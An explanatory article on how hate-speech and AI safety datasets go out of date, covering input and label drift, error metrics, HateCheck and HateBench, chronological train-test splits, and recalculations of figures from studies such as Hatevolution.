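# Keeping hate-speech and AI safety datasets up to date

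## What goes out of date in a hate-speech or safety dataset

Hate speech is most commonly defined as abuse aimed at people because of their race, gender or another protected characteristic. There is far too much of it for moderators to review by hand. Röttger (2023), in *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, cites Meta's own figures showing that hate speech accounted for only 0.02% of content views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2022, yet the company removed more than 13.5 million pieces of it. Moderation at that scale depends on classifiers, which are programs that learn from human-labelled examples to sort texts into categories such as hateful and non-hateful. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, use similar datasets to train their models to avoid harmful answers and to test whether the training worked.

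A hate-speech or safety dataset goes stale, meaning it becomes less fit for use, when slang, norms, laws and AI models change after its release and nobody updates it. Röttger lists "hate speech today = hate speech tomorrow" among four simplifying assumptions that much of the field's apparent progress has rested on.

### Three kinds of dataset

A classifier's training set consists of labelled posts, such as the comment "People from that country are all thieves" with the label "hateful". The classifier learns from many thousands of these examples which wording tends to go with each label.

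Test sets also pair texts with labels, but developers keep them out of training and use them to count a finished system's errors. A typical item is "It makes me sick when people call immigrants thieves", labeled "non-hateful" because the writer repeats an insult to oppose it. For a language model, the test items are usually prompts, and developers use a scoring rule to judge whether each answer is safe. A benchmark is a test set that many groups share to compare systems.

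Preference data and red-team data are made for language models. In preference data, an annotator compares two responses to the same prompt. For example, a user asks for a joke mocking some nationality, one response supplies it, the other declines and offers a joke about airports, and the annotator marks the second as better. Red-team data contains prompts or conversations that testers wrote to bring out harmful behaviour, often with ratings. A tester might spend several turns coaxing a model to insult a religious group, then score how bad the replies were. The model responses in these datasets come from a particular model at a particular date, so the data can age even when human language doesn't change.

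### Counting errors

Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful.

| | Classifier flags the post | Classifier lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful (100) | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Not hateful (900) | 40 false positives | 860 true negatives |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, 80/120 or 0.67. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, 80/100 or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.73. The same formula gives 0.97 for the non-hateful class. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for both classes, 0.85.

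Accuracy (94% in this case) is a poor guide, because a classifier that never flags anything would reach 90%. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and found a real example of this problem. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, had an F1 of zero on the hateful class in every year but reached 0.83 on the non-hateful class.

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) prioritize recall because a false negative leaves a harmful comment undetected. They trained a classifier on one collection of toxic comments and tested it on another, DynaHate, which people wrote with a model in the loop to produce hard cases. Recall was 0.71, so the classifier missed 29 of every 100 toxic entries. They also report missed posts as a share of *all* posts, which is easy to confuse with the share of toxic posts missed. In the table above,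 the first figure would be 2% and the second 20%.

F1 can also fall from one year to the next simply because hateful posts have become rarer, even if the language and the classifier stay the same. If the hateful posts in the example fall from 100 to 50 in 1,000, and the classifier still catches 80% of them and wrongly flags the same share of the rest, it has 40 true positives, 10 false negatives and about 42 false positives. Its F1 on hateful posts drops from 0.73 to 0.61.

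### HateCheck, a test suite that stays fixed

HateCheck, which Röttger and co-authors published in 2021, is a good example of a fixed test set because it was carefully made. It consists of 29 functional tests, each of which checks one ability, such as recognising a threat, recognising hate phrased as a question, or not flagging a sentence that quotes hate to condemn it. The team drew the tests from earlier research and interviews with civil society groups, wrote the cases themselves rather than sampling posts from a platform, and had annotators check them.

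The suite's 3,728 items cover seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), which still uses the suite, counts 553 sentence templates that name a target, 421 of which appear unchanged for all seven groups. If a classifier makes more errors on one group's version of those 421 templates, only the group's name can explain the difference.

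The suite is old but still reveals model errors. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3 misjudged 94% of the items that quote hate speech in order to oppose it, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the suite to ten languages but omits the tests for reclaimed slurs and for slurs with innocent homonyms, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends it to Southeast Asian languages, including Tagalog and Thai. This later work adds no new words to the English items, which still cover only seven groups.

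A good HateCheck score is a doubtful guide to how well a model handles newer speech. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked their 20 models on HateCheck and again on the dated Reddit posts, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.27 (1 means identical order, −1 reversed order). The classifier with the best HateCheck score, a macro F1 of 0.95, scored 0.59 on the Reddit posts, while GPT-4o scored 0.74 on HateCheck and 0.71 on Reddit. The paper describes the correlation as negative, but the data are too weak to support that. The 90% interval runs from −0.59 to 0.13, and the intervals for all eight comparisons between fixed and time-sensitive tests include zero. The HateCheck ranking still gave no usable prediction of the Reddit ranking. The Reddit posts also come from a Singaporean dataset, so place as well as time may explain some of the mismatch.

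Like most safety benchmarks, HateCheck is fixed. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 186 of them (89%) evaluate models on fixed data chosen in advance. The exceptions they mention include benchmarks that draw on current news and forums and others that repeat human evaluations bimonthly. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 benchmarks and classed 137 of their GitHub repositories and 96 of their Hugging Face datasets as stale, meaning poorly maintained. A neglected repository can still hold sound items, such as HateCheck's on counter speech, but nobody is likely to be correcting the items that are out of date.

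Part of the reason is that no one has settled whose job this is. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, point out that software libraries have version numbers and deprecation notices, but there is no comparable way to mark a benchmark as obsolete. One developer they interviewed had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether anybody had adopted it. Interviewees in industry said they relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback instead of published tests. Five interviews is a small sample, but the findings fit the two surveys.

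### What changes around the data

New words are the clearest example. Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage that meant the same thing (a word like "doomscrolling"), so the correct label did not change. Six of the 20 models labeled the two versions differently in more than 10% of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9%. Some of the models that never changed their label gave every sentence the same one, so a low rate doesn't always mean that a model handles new words well.

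Old words also pick up new meanings. "Gammon" meant ham before it became a British political insult. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) compiled a lexicon of 19 everyday words, including "snowflake", that acquired a derogatory sense and kept the harmless one. Fixed word lists handle such words badly, because a filter misses the insult if "snowflake" is left off the list and flags weather reports if it is included. Nineteen is not a reliable count of such words, because the team relied partly on two language models to narrow down 21,263 candidates, and single runs of the two overlapped on only about 5% of words. The team was also unlikely to find words that had lost a derogatory sense, because its historical source was newspapers, which rarely printed slurs.

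A slur can also lose its hateful meaning in some uses when members of the targeted group reclaim it for themselves. The right label then depends on who is speaking and who they are with. HateCheck has 81 templates for such uses, and Llama-3 got 71% of the reclaimed-slur items wrong in the 2025 test.

The targets and topics of hate speech shift with events. Di Bonaventura and colleagues note that certain terms for Asian communities became more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic. A dataset from before 2020 would contain these terms but understate their hostility. Xin and colleagues add that abuse of one group can grow while the overall statistics of the text barely change, so a moderator watching only those statistics may miss it.

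People change their spelling to get past filters, for example by replacing letters with digits ("id1ot") or adding a space inside a word. HateCheck covers several such tricks, and Mistral missed 33% of the hateful items with added spaces. But a fixed test suite can only include tricks its makers had seen, and users invent new ones once a platform starts catching the old ones.

Labels also go out of date when the rules change. A platform or a legislature may add a group to its list of protected characteristics or drop one, which changes the status of old posts. Even small changes can matter. To build training data, *CoPE* (2025) turned each content policy into some 15 to 25 variants and relabelled the same texts under every one. Small changes of definition were enough to give identical content contradictory labels.

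Some prompts go out of date because models improve. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated a study that had asked language models for hateful text about 34 identity groups. GPT-4 originally gave 312 hateful responses out of 1,836, but the version available for the rerun gave none. Two newer OpenAI models also gave none, while Mistral-Instruct gave 1,253. The old prompts therefore no longer reveal differences between these OpenAI models, though they still draw hateful text from Mistral. The exact counts deserve some caution, because the older model OPT went from 310 hateful responses to 742 even though its version had not changed. One obvious difference between the studies is that people labelled the responses in the original and a language model labelled them in the rerun. That model's errors were mostly harmless responses labelled as hateful,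 so they are unlikely to explain GPT-4's zero. Other prompts may still draw hateful text from GPT-4.

Test items can also leak. Once a benchmark is public, its items may end up in the next model's training data, and a good score may then reflect memory. This can happen even when the items are still accurate.

### Input drift and label drift

The mix of texts *x* that people produce is p(x), and the chance that *y* is the correct label for a given text is p(y|x). Input drift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. Label drift is a change in p(y|x), so the same text now deserves a different label. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) produces both artificially with images, blurring the pictures and keeping the labels for input drift, and keeping the pictures and shuffling the labels for label drift.

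The names vary, which causes confusion. Machine-learning papers mostly use "covariate shift" for input drift and "concept drift" for label drift. "Label shift" means something different from label drift. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines it as a change in p(y), the share of each class, as when hateful posts fell from 100 to 50 in 1,000 in the example above.

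One example of input drift is the spelling "id1ot" in a sentence abusing a protected group. Under unchanged guidelines, the sentence was hateful ten years ago and is hateful now. The classifier fails on it only because its training data had no such spelling. Adding labelled examples closes the gap, and nothing in the old data contradicts them. A change of setting creates the same kind of gap. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ToxicChat, a dataset of real user queries to chatbots, on which models trained on existing harmful-content datasets did poorly. Those models lacked examples of how people talk to a chatbot.

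A policy change can cause label drift, and *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) gives a very clear example. Its test data covers three groups (Trump voters, furries and homeless people), each with 354 hateful texts and 106 non-hateful ones. The experimenters removed one group from the policy's protected list and relabelled its 354 hateful texts as non-hateful, without changing the texts.

Now imagine that a developer had trained on those 354 texts and, when the policy changed, left them alone and added 100 fresh texts of the same sort with the new label. The training data would then call such texts hateful 354 times out of 454. A classifier that learned the frequencies faithfully would put the probability of "hateful" at 78% and go on flagging them. The developer would need more than 354 new examples merely to tip the balance. Relabelling the old ones settles the matter with no collecting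 at all. (Deleting them would also remove the contradiction, at the price of the examples.)

Outdated labels do more damage in a test set, because adding new items doesn't correct the scores on old ones. The three groups contain 1,380 items in total. Under the outdated labels, a classifier that applied the new policy perfectly would get 1,026 right, or 74%, while one that ignored the change could get 100%.

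Real cases are often mixed. "Gammon and eggs" is still harmless, and new posts that plainly use the word as an insult are input drift. But the correct label for "what a gammon", with no other context, may have changed. Di Bonaventura and colleagues consider such shifts notoriously hard to separate and do not try to. A maintainer can at least show current annotators a sample of old items containing the word. If they agree with the old labels, the dataset needs new examples. Otherwise, it needs re-annotation, a fresh round of labelling under current guidelines.

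Refused prompts and leaked items fall outside this scheme, since their text and labels may still be right and only the models have changed, but they do need replacing.

| What changes | Example | Kind of change | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | "doomscrolling" | Input drift | Sample current posts and label them |
| New meanings of old words | "gammon" | Input drift, some label drift | Sample posts with the new sense; relabel old items that have become ambiguous |
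| New targets and topics | Hostility to Asian communities in the pandemic | Input drift; label drift where a term grows harsher | Sample posts about the new target; relabel items with the harsher term |
| Reclaimed terms | A slur as a self-description | Label drift | Relabel, with annotators who know the group's usage |
| Policies or laws | A group leaves the protected list | Label drift | Relabel under the new rules |
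| Evasive spellings | "id1ot" | Input drift | Sample current posts; have people write examples that fool the current classifier |
| Prompts that newer models all refuse | The HateBench prompts on recent OpenAI models | Change in the models | Write new prompts against current models |
| Leaked test items | A public benchmark in a training corpus | Change in the models | Replace items on a schedule, in dated versions |

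## Measuring how stale a dataset or classifier has become

The basic test of staleness compares two classifiers on the same recent posts. One is trained on older posts, and the other partly on posts from the same period as the test posts. If the two training sets are the same size and annotators labelled them under the same rules, the difference in scores estimates how much the age of the data lowers performance.

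Most published scores can't show how much worse a classifier performs as its training data ages, because researchers usually test on a random part of the dataset. Posts from every month then appear in both the training and test sets, so a classifier tested on abuse about a news story was probably trained on other abuse about the same story. Once a platform deploys the classifier, it has to classify posts about stories that happened after its training data ended. A chronological split, with earlier posts for training and later ones for testing, comes closer to those conditions.

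### How to run the comparison

1. Keep the date on which each post was written, along with its text and label.
2. Set aside posts from the most recent period as the test set.
3. Build one training set from posts written before that period, and another of the same size from the whole span, recent period included. No training post may also appear in the test set.
4. Give both training sets the same share of hateful posts.
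5. Train the same kind of classifier on each set, several times with different random seeds, and compare the average scores month by month.

Published datasets sometimes lack the dates of their posts. For *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) had to download two datasets from Twitter again because the published versions lacked the dates or the text, and one shrank from 6,928 tweets to 3,962. Twitter's ID numbers increase over time, so a maintainer who has kept only the text and the IDs can still sort the posts chronologically.

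The classifier trained on old posts and the one trained with recent posts need to be tested on the same posts, because later posts may be harder or easier to classify than earlier ones. In *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024) use a method that helps when recent data is scarce. They split the recent period into four parts and test on one part at a time. For each test, they train the "recent" classifier on a sample the size of the old training set, drawn from the old posts and the other three parts combined.

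A dataset that covers many years can show how fast a classifier's performance decays on newer data and whether it also decays on older data. In *Building for Tomorrow*, Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022) train a classifier on each year, test it on every year, and average the results that share the same gap between training and test years. A gap of +2 means that the test data is two years newer than the training data. On three datasets covering 6 to 19 years, none of them about hate speech, they found that classifiers of book reviews held up better than classifiers of social media posts. The classifier that did best on its own year also tended to do best on later years. Testing on data from the training year may therefore be enough to pick the right classifier, even when it overstates how well that classifier will do later.

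The procedure applies beyond hate speech and works equally well for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

### Four studies from 2020 to 2024

Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *Time of Your Hate*, studied how long a classifier stays reliable at detecting hate in Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. They worked on a website that maps such hate daily, using a classifier trained on data from 2017. For the study, they trained AlBERTo, an Italian version of the language model BERT, and a simpler model, a support vector machine, on about 11,000 tweets, nearly all from 2015 to 2017. They tested both on six monthly samples of about 2,000 tweets, from September 2018 to February 2019. AlBERTo's F1 on hateful tweets fell from 0.557 to 0.330, and the simpler model's from 0.540 to 0.256. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No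 Time Like the Present*, cite these losses as large enough to severely impair a real system.

The losses are mostly an illusion. Over the same six months the hateful share of the samples fell from 32.5% to 8.6%, which lowers F1 by itself. Two other figures don't depend on that share: the detection rate, which is recall on the hateful class, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-hateful posts that a classifier flags. The published precision and recall imply that AlBERTo's detection rate *rose* from 54% to 71%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 24%. A classifier that kept its September rates exactly would have scored about 0.32 on the February tweets, and AlBERTo scored 0.33. The same sum for the simpler model gives 0.25, against an actual score of 0.26. In other words, the rarity of hateful tweets accounts for the whole fall. (The rarity itself may be partly an error.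 Florio and colleagues suspect that annotators labelled the 2019 tweets inconsistently because their guidelines used older examples.)

The second experiment is better evidence of staleness because it holds the test month fixed and changes the training data. On the February tweets, AlBERTo's macro F1 was 0.587 when trained on the old set, which was two to four years old, and 0.679 when trained on about 10,000 tweets from the previous five months. Training on only the 2,000 tweets from January, a fifth of the size of the old set, gave 0.673.

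Even here, the gain may not come entirely from newer training data. The classifier trained on five recent months detected only 54% of February's hateful tweets, compared with 71% for the old one, but it wrongly flagged 9% of the other tweets rather than 24%. Part of the improvement may come from flagging fewer tweets, which helps in a month with little hate. A maintainer could get some of that improvement without retraining by raising the old classifier's threshold, the score above which it flags a post. The old tweets were also shorter, because the software that collected them cut off anything beyond 140 characters.

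Justen and colleagues used a much larger dataset of 256,173 comments that readers sent to a German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Moderators had rejected about 17,000 of them, and those decisions served as the labels. As in the steps above, they used equal-sized training sets and a shared test set. On comments from the last eight months of that period, the classifier trained only on earlier comments had an F1 of 0.590, and the one trained on comments from the whole period had an F1 of 0.632.

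The monthly gap between the two was 0.038 in November 2019, shrank to 0.010 in January, jumped to 0.117 in March 2020 and was 0.099 in June. This looks more like a single shock than steady ageing. "Corona" appeared more than 3,000 times in comments in March and April but never in the older training set. The comparison probably understates the damage, since only about a third of the "recent" training set came from the test period.

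However, both classifiers got worse between November and June. The older one lost 0.18, and the one with recent data lost 0.12. Without the comparison, a newspaper would have blamed the whole 0.18 on old training data. The cause of the shared loss is hard to know. The class shares may have shifted from month to month, and a change in how strict the moderators were would look the same in the scores as a change in what readers wrote.

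Justen and colleagues also split the data into five four-month blocks of 5,007 comments each. Training on one block and testing on a later one lowered F1 by as much as 0.31. Training on a later block and testing on an earlier one reduced F1 little or not at all. They attribute this to the news building on old stories, so that recent comments still contain much of the older vocabulary.

Jin and colleagues compared random and chronological splits on five datasets in four languages. They kept the share of abusive posts the same in every split, which rules out the problem in the Italian monthly scores. The table gives the macro F1 of a standard language model they trained on each dataset.

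| Dataset | Period covered | Random split | Chronological split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | 0.833 | 0.663 | −0.169 |
| Italian tweets, immigrants, Muslims and Roma | 26 months | 0.749 | 0.651 | −0.097 |
| Spanish tweets, several kinds of hate | 10 months | 0.734 | 0.727 | −0.008 |
| Chinese posts, sexism | 8 years | 0.775 | 0.768 | −0.007 |
| English tweets, general abuse | 10 days | 0.885 | 0.880 | −0.005 |

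Jin and colleagues conclude that longer periods bring larger losses in performance, but the Chinese dataset covers by far the longest period and showed almost no loss. How the researchers collected the posts seems to matter more. The Chinese team searched for general terms such as "feminism". The search terms for the first English dataset included the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show, and tweets about its contestants filled the later part of the data. A model that had not seen the names Kat and Andre in training did not recognise insults aimed at them as sexist. In a version of the model already adapted to hate speech, the detection rate for abusive tweets fell from 84% to 40%, but false alarms also fell, from 8% to 3%, so the model was missing abuse on an unfamiliar topic rather than making more errors of every kind. Deleting topic-specific words from the data narrowed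 the gap in macro F1 from 0.129 to 0.097.

One weakness of the design is that the random and chronological splits contain different test posts. Jin and colleagues also ran OpenAssistant, a chatbot which they had not trained on these datasets, and it scored 0.07 higher on the late English tweets than on the random sample. The late tweets were therefore not harder in themselves, which makes the trained model's drop in score on them more convincing as evidence of staleness.

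Ushio and Camacho-Collados asked whether old training data lowers scores more for hate speech detection than for other tasks. They trained ten language models on five tasks, all with tweets, and compared old training data with data that included the test period. Old data lowered scores by an average of 4.5 points (out of 100) for hate speech, 2.4 for finding names of people, places and organisations, 1.7 for deciding what a name refers to, and 0.8 for classifying topics. There was no loss for classifying sentiment as positive or negative (−0.1). They suggest that scores fall when the answer depends on knowing particular people and events, whereas a sentence like "I think I'm in love" is positive in any year.

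The hate-speech result comes from the same English tweets as Jin and colleagues' largest loss, so the two are not independent. The hate-speech training data runs to 3 March 2015, and the test data covers only the next eleven days of tweets about the same cooking show. The two training sets also had different shares of hateful tweets. When Ushio and Camacho-Collados evened out the shares, the average benefit of recent data fell from 5.2% to 3.1%, and for two of the ten models it disappeared.

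They also found that labelled examples from the test period helped most of the ten models, even though all ten had read unlabelled text from that period before being trained to detect hate. On the tasks where only some models had read text from the test period, those models' performance dropped about as much as the others'. Switching to a newer language model is therefore not a safe substitute for labelling recent posts, at least with older, smaller models like these.

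### Hatevolution and its Reddit posts

*Hatevolution* (2025) tested 20 existing models without training any of them on old or new posts. Di Bonaventura and colleagues had the models classify each text as "respectful" or "toxic", calculated a macro F1 for every year from 2017 to 2022, and averaged the six yearly scores with equal weight. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.708, followed by FLAN-T5-xl at 0.683. Most models scored lower on hateful posts from 2022 than on those from 2017, but higher on non-hateful ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues read this as a sign that the models rely on older word associations and miss newer ones, such as "gammon" as an insult.

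That explanation is doubtful for GPT-4o, whose training data runs to October 2023, later than every post in the test. It also fits the posts badly. They come from a collection described in *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data* (Haber, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023). About 81% of the comments in it are Indonesian and 11% Malay, because the team filtered out English. The team then ran the data through Google Translate to test an English classifier. Both test sets have 3,000 items, so the "English version" in *Hatevolution* is almost certainly this translation, which would contain little new English slang.

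The labels are also broader than hate speech. Haber and colleagues marked any attack on an identifiable target. Of the 945 attacks in their test set, 679 are aimed at individuals and only 81 at a social group. In just under half of cases, all three annotators agreed on whether a comment was an attack. The yearly scores therefore measure how well models spot insults in machine-translated Indonesian. They still show how easily a change in the data can be mistaken for a change in the models.

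### Checking the balance of the classes

The evidence comes from FLAN-T5-small, the weak model that never correctly flagged a hateful post. Its F1 on non-hateful posts nevertheless rose from 0.671 in 2017 to 0.828 in 2022. A model that answers "not hateful" every time finds all the non-hateful posts, so its recall on that class is 1. Its precision is *p*, the share of posts that are not hateful. This gives

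F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*), and therefore *p* = F1 / (2 − F1).

The result is 0.50 for 2017 and 0.71 for 2022, so the hateful share of the test posts fell from about 50% to 29%. The drop may not reflect a change on Reddit, because Haber and colleagues picked most of their comments with a list of abusive keywords or a classifier that flagged likely attacks. They picked only a minority at random.

A classifier's F1 can fall simply because a smaller share of the test posts are hateful. Suppose a classifier always detects 80% of hateful posts and raises false alarms on 20% of the others. If 500 of 1,000 posts are hateful, it has 400 true positives, 100 false negatives and 100 false positives, and its F1 on hateful posts is 0.80. If 290 are hateful, it has 232 true positives, 58 false negatives and 142 false positives, and its F1 is 0.70.

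GPT-4o's hateful F1 fell by more than that, from 0.762 to 0.603. We can use the published scores to work out how much of the fall is real. The F1 for either class equals 2*T* / (2*T* + *E*), where *T* is the number of posts correctly placed in that class and *E* is the total number of errors, which is the same for both classes. For 2017, GPT-4o's two scores (0.762 and 0.737) mean 1.6 true positives and 1.4 true negatives for every error. True positives are therefore 1.6 of every 4 posts, or 40%. Hateful posts make up 49.5%, so the detection rate is 40/49.5, or 81%. The table repeats the calculation for four models.

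| Model | Hateful F1, 2017 and 2022 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.762, 0.603 | 81%, 81% | 31%, 36% |
| mT0-large | 0.505, 0.381 | 49%, 49% | 44%, 44% |
| Perspective API | 0.494, 0.443 | 35%, 34% | 8%, 8% |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.718, 0.500 | 79%, 70% | 41%, 45% |

GPT-4o was just as good at finding hateful posts from 2022 as from 2017. It raised more false alarms on the 2022 posts, but its score would have dropped to about 0.64 even at its 2017 rates, so the change in class balance accounts for roughly four-fifths of the drop. Di Bonaventura and colleagues use mT0-large, an open model from 2022, as their example of a model whose detection of hate declines, but its detection and false-alarm rates hardly changed. Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer, was equally stable. FLAN-T5-large seems to have got worse, but this is uncertain because the 2017 scores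 are consistent with a sample of only about 120 posts, about 60 of them hateful. At that sample size, a detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

Anyone who tracks a classifier over time should report, for each period, the number of posts, the share that is hateful, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. F1 can be included but shouldn't be reported alone. Each period's sample also needs about 250 hateful posts to estimate an 80% detection rate to within five percentage points. If one post in ten is hateful, that means labelling about 2,500 random posts.

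These rates are not a complete safeguard. A detection rate can fall because hateful posts have become subtler, which is a real problem for the platform, or because the labeling standard has changed and annotators now count milder posts as hateful.

### Do fixed benchmarks predict the yearly scores?

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also ranked the 20 models on four fixed benchmarks and compared each ranking with the one from the Reddit posts. The benchmarks were HateCheck; Dynabench, which consists of examples written to fool classifiers; HateXplain; and the Implicit Hate Corpus, which concentrates on indirect hate. All four published correlations are negative, but their 90% intervals all include zero. The intervals also include zero for the four comparisons with the test of new words, where the correlations run from −0.31 to 0.19.

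A bigger problem is that the coefficients don't match the scores printed in the same paper. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. For HateCheck and the Reddit average, the squared differences add up to 396, and the formula gives 1 − 2,376/7,980, or +0.70.

| Fixed benchmark | Published correlation with Reddit ranking | Published 90% interval | Recalculated from the printed scores |
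|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 | −0.59 to 0.13 | +0.70 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 | −0.50 to 0.24 | +0.70 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 | −0.58 to 0.14 | +0.75 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 | −0.60 to 0.11 | +0.66 |

With the paper's own formula for intervals, none of the recalculated correlations has an interval that includes zero. A different definition of the yearly ranking could in principle explain why they differ from the published correlations, but the correlations among the fixed benchmarks differ too. The printed scores for HateCheck and Dynabench give a correlation of 0.93, while the paper reports 0.39. An error in the ranking step seems the most likely cause.

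This overturns the earlier conclusion, based on the −0.27 figure, that HateCheck results did not usefully predict the Reddit ranking. Models that did well on HateCheck mostly did well on the Reddit posts. The main exceptions are three of the four classifiers trained on adversarial examples, which rank far higher on HateCheck than on Reddit. Without them, the correlation rises to 0.875.

Some of these 20 models give nearly the same answer to everything, so any benchmark will rank them at the bottom. A high correlation across such a mixed group is therefore little help in choosing between two good classifiers. It also doesn't measure how well a model performs. The model that scored highest on HateCheck did far worse on the Reddit posts.

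### Testing models on new words

The 341 sentence pairs test new language more directly, because the sentences in each pair differ only in one recent coinage. The pairs come from NeoBench, a collection of words that emerged between 2020 and 2023, and three members of the team labelled them as hateful or not. Perspective API did best overall, changing its answer in 3% of pairs and achieving the highest macro F1, 0.707. GPT-4o changed its answer in 9% of pairs and had a macro F1 of 0.664. The kind of coinage made little difference. On average, answers changed in 6.5% of pairs for words built from existing ones, such as "doomscrolling", 6.4% for wholly new terms, such as "long covid", and 5.3% for old words with new meanings.

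Only about 21 of the 341 sentences are hateful, a count calculated from the score of OpenAI's Moderation API, which gave every sentence the same label. The flip rates therefore mostly measure how models treat harmless sentences, and the macro F1 scores depend heavily on the 21 hateful ones. Nobody tested whether swapping in an ordinary synonym also changes the models' answers. Some models may change their answer after almost any change of wording, whether or not the word is new.

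The words were also not very new to the models, since GPT-4o's training data covers nearly the whole period in which they emerged. A fair test of a model released in 2026 would need words coined after its training data ends, an ordinary synonym for each as a control, and many more hateful sentences. Teenagers' slang is an obvious source of new words. Di Bonaventura and colleagues point out that this kind of test is easier to repeat than the one on Reddit posts, because social media data has become hard to collect, while Wiktionary and Urban Dictionary can supply the words.

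## Finding and sampling new hateful language as it appears

A maintainer needs recent posts to update a stale dataset. Collecting them takes five steps: choosing sources, looking for new terms and meanings, drawing a sample, labelling it, and storing each post with its date and context.

The best source of new hateful language is the platform where the classifier will be used. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter OpenAI built for the text that goes into and out of its language models. OpenAI tested the filter on real user traffic and measured its average precision, which averages precision over all possible thresholds (1 is perfect). Trained on about 90,000 public examples, the filter scored 0.417 on hateful content. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised that to 0.551, and adding a further 60,000 labelled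 samples of the traffic raised it to 0.843.

Sources also differ in whom people attack. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled 240,000 random tweets from a single day in September 2022, 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Their definition covers hate based on political affiliation, which made up 66% of the hate in the German sample. In two-thirds of the 12 samples, political hate made up a much larger share of the hate than it does in research datasets. Classifiers did better where existing datasets covered the groups that people attack (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data made no clear difference. But there were only 12 samples, and India had both the most hate and the highest average precision, a measure that tends to rise with the share of hateful posts, so better coverage may not be the whole explanation.

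### Watching for new words and themes

The HALTT lexicon of everyday words that became insults shows how to record a change of meaning. Franzese and colleagues merged nine word lists and looked up the entries in Wiktionary, which separates a word's senses, tags some as derogatory and sometimes gives dated quotations. They kept the 2,503 words that had both a neutral and a derogatory sense and appeared at least four times in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and at least four times in online posts from 2001 to 2024.

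A small language model then checked whether each word's definitions included both an offensive and a harmless sense. The team gave it the definitions without the word, so that the word's present reputation could not affect the result. This step cut the list to 522 words. Two larger models classified each remaining word as hateful or not, once in the role of an early 20th-century linguist and once as a modern one. Words classified differently in the two roles became candidates. Because single runs agreed little, the team ran each model ten times, pooled its candidates and kept the 23 words that both models had found. After reading examples, they dropped four, including "troll". The final 19 words have 117 recorded senses, 44 of them derogatory.

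As a check, the team picked five words in advance, including "karen" and "snowflake", and all five were kept. However, the prompt for the historical role told the models that "snowflake" was not offensive, which weakens the check.

HALTT's main limit for a maintainer is that it starts from dictionaries, so it can't find a term that they don't list yet. Its counts also combine a word's different senses. "Snowflake" appears 10,836 times in the old newspapers and 1,923 times in the modern posts, but these totals don't show when the insult caught on. The format, with one entry per sense, a definition and dated examples, is still worth copying. Comparing monthly word counts would catch new coinages sooner, but someone would still have to read the posts to spot an old word with a new meaning.

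New themes can also appear without new words. Mustafa and Japkowicz (2024), in *Monitoring the evolution of antisemitic discourse on extremist social media using BERT*, track them by turning each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings lie close together. The system sorts the first batch of posts into two clusters. With each later batch, it checks how far the new posts lie from the centre of each cluster, splits a cluster if too many are outliers, and adjusts all the clusters slightly. It ended with nine clusters. A cluster about supposed Jewish control of the economy came first, and others about culture and politics split off from it.

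The system's value as an early warning is unproven. Mustafa and Japkowicz compared only its final clusters with those of other methods, and a standard method called Birch did about as well when set to find nine clusters. They had also gathered the posts by searching for known antisemitic terms, so the data could not include a theme whose posts used none of those terms. The outlier rule, as printed, requires a distance above one cut-off and below a second, lower one, which no post can satisfy. Anyone reusing the method would have to set a working rule and test it on past posts.

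### Why random samples contain so little hate

If 0.5% of posts are hateful, 10,000 random posts contain about 50 hateful ones, give or take 14. If one hateful post in 20 uses a new term, only two or three of the 50 will include it. Measuring an 80% detection rate to within five points requires 250 hateful posts, and finding that many would mean labelling about 50,000 random posts.

That is expensive. For *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers about $5,000 to label 9,667 tweets three times each, or roughly 52 cents a tweet. At that price, labelling 50,000 posts would cost about $26,000. The 0.5% rate is realistic. Across the *HateDay* samples, an average of 0.7% of tweets were hateful, and the Kenyan sample had only 31 hateful tweets out of 20,000.

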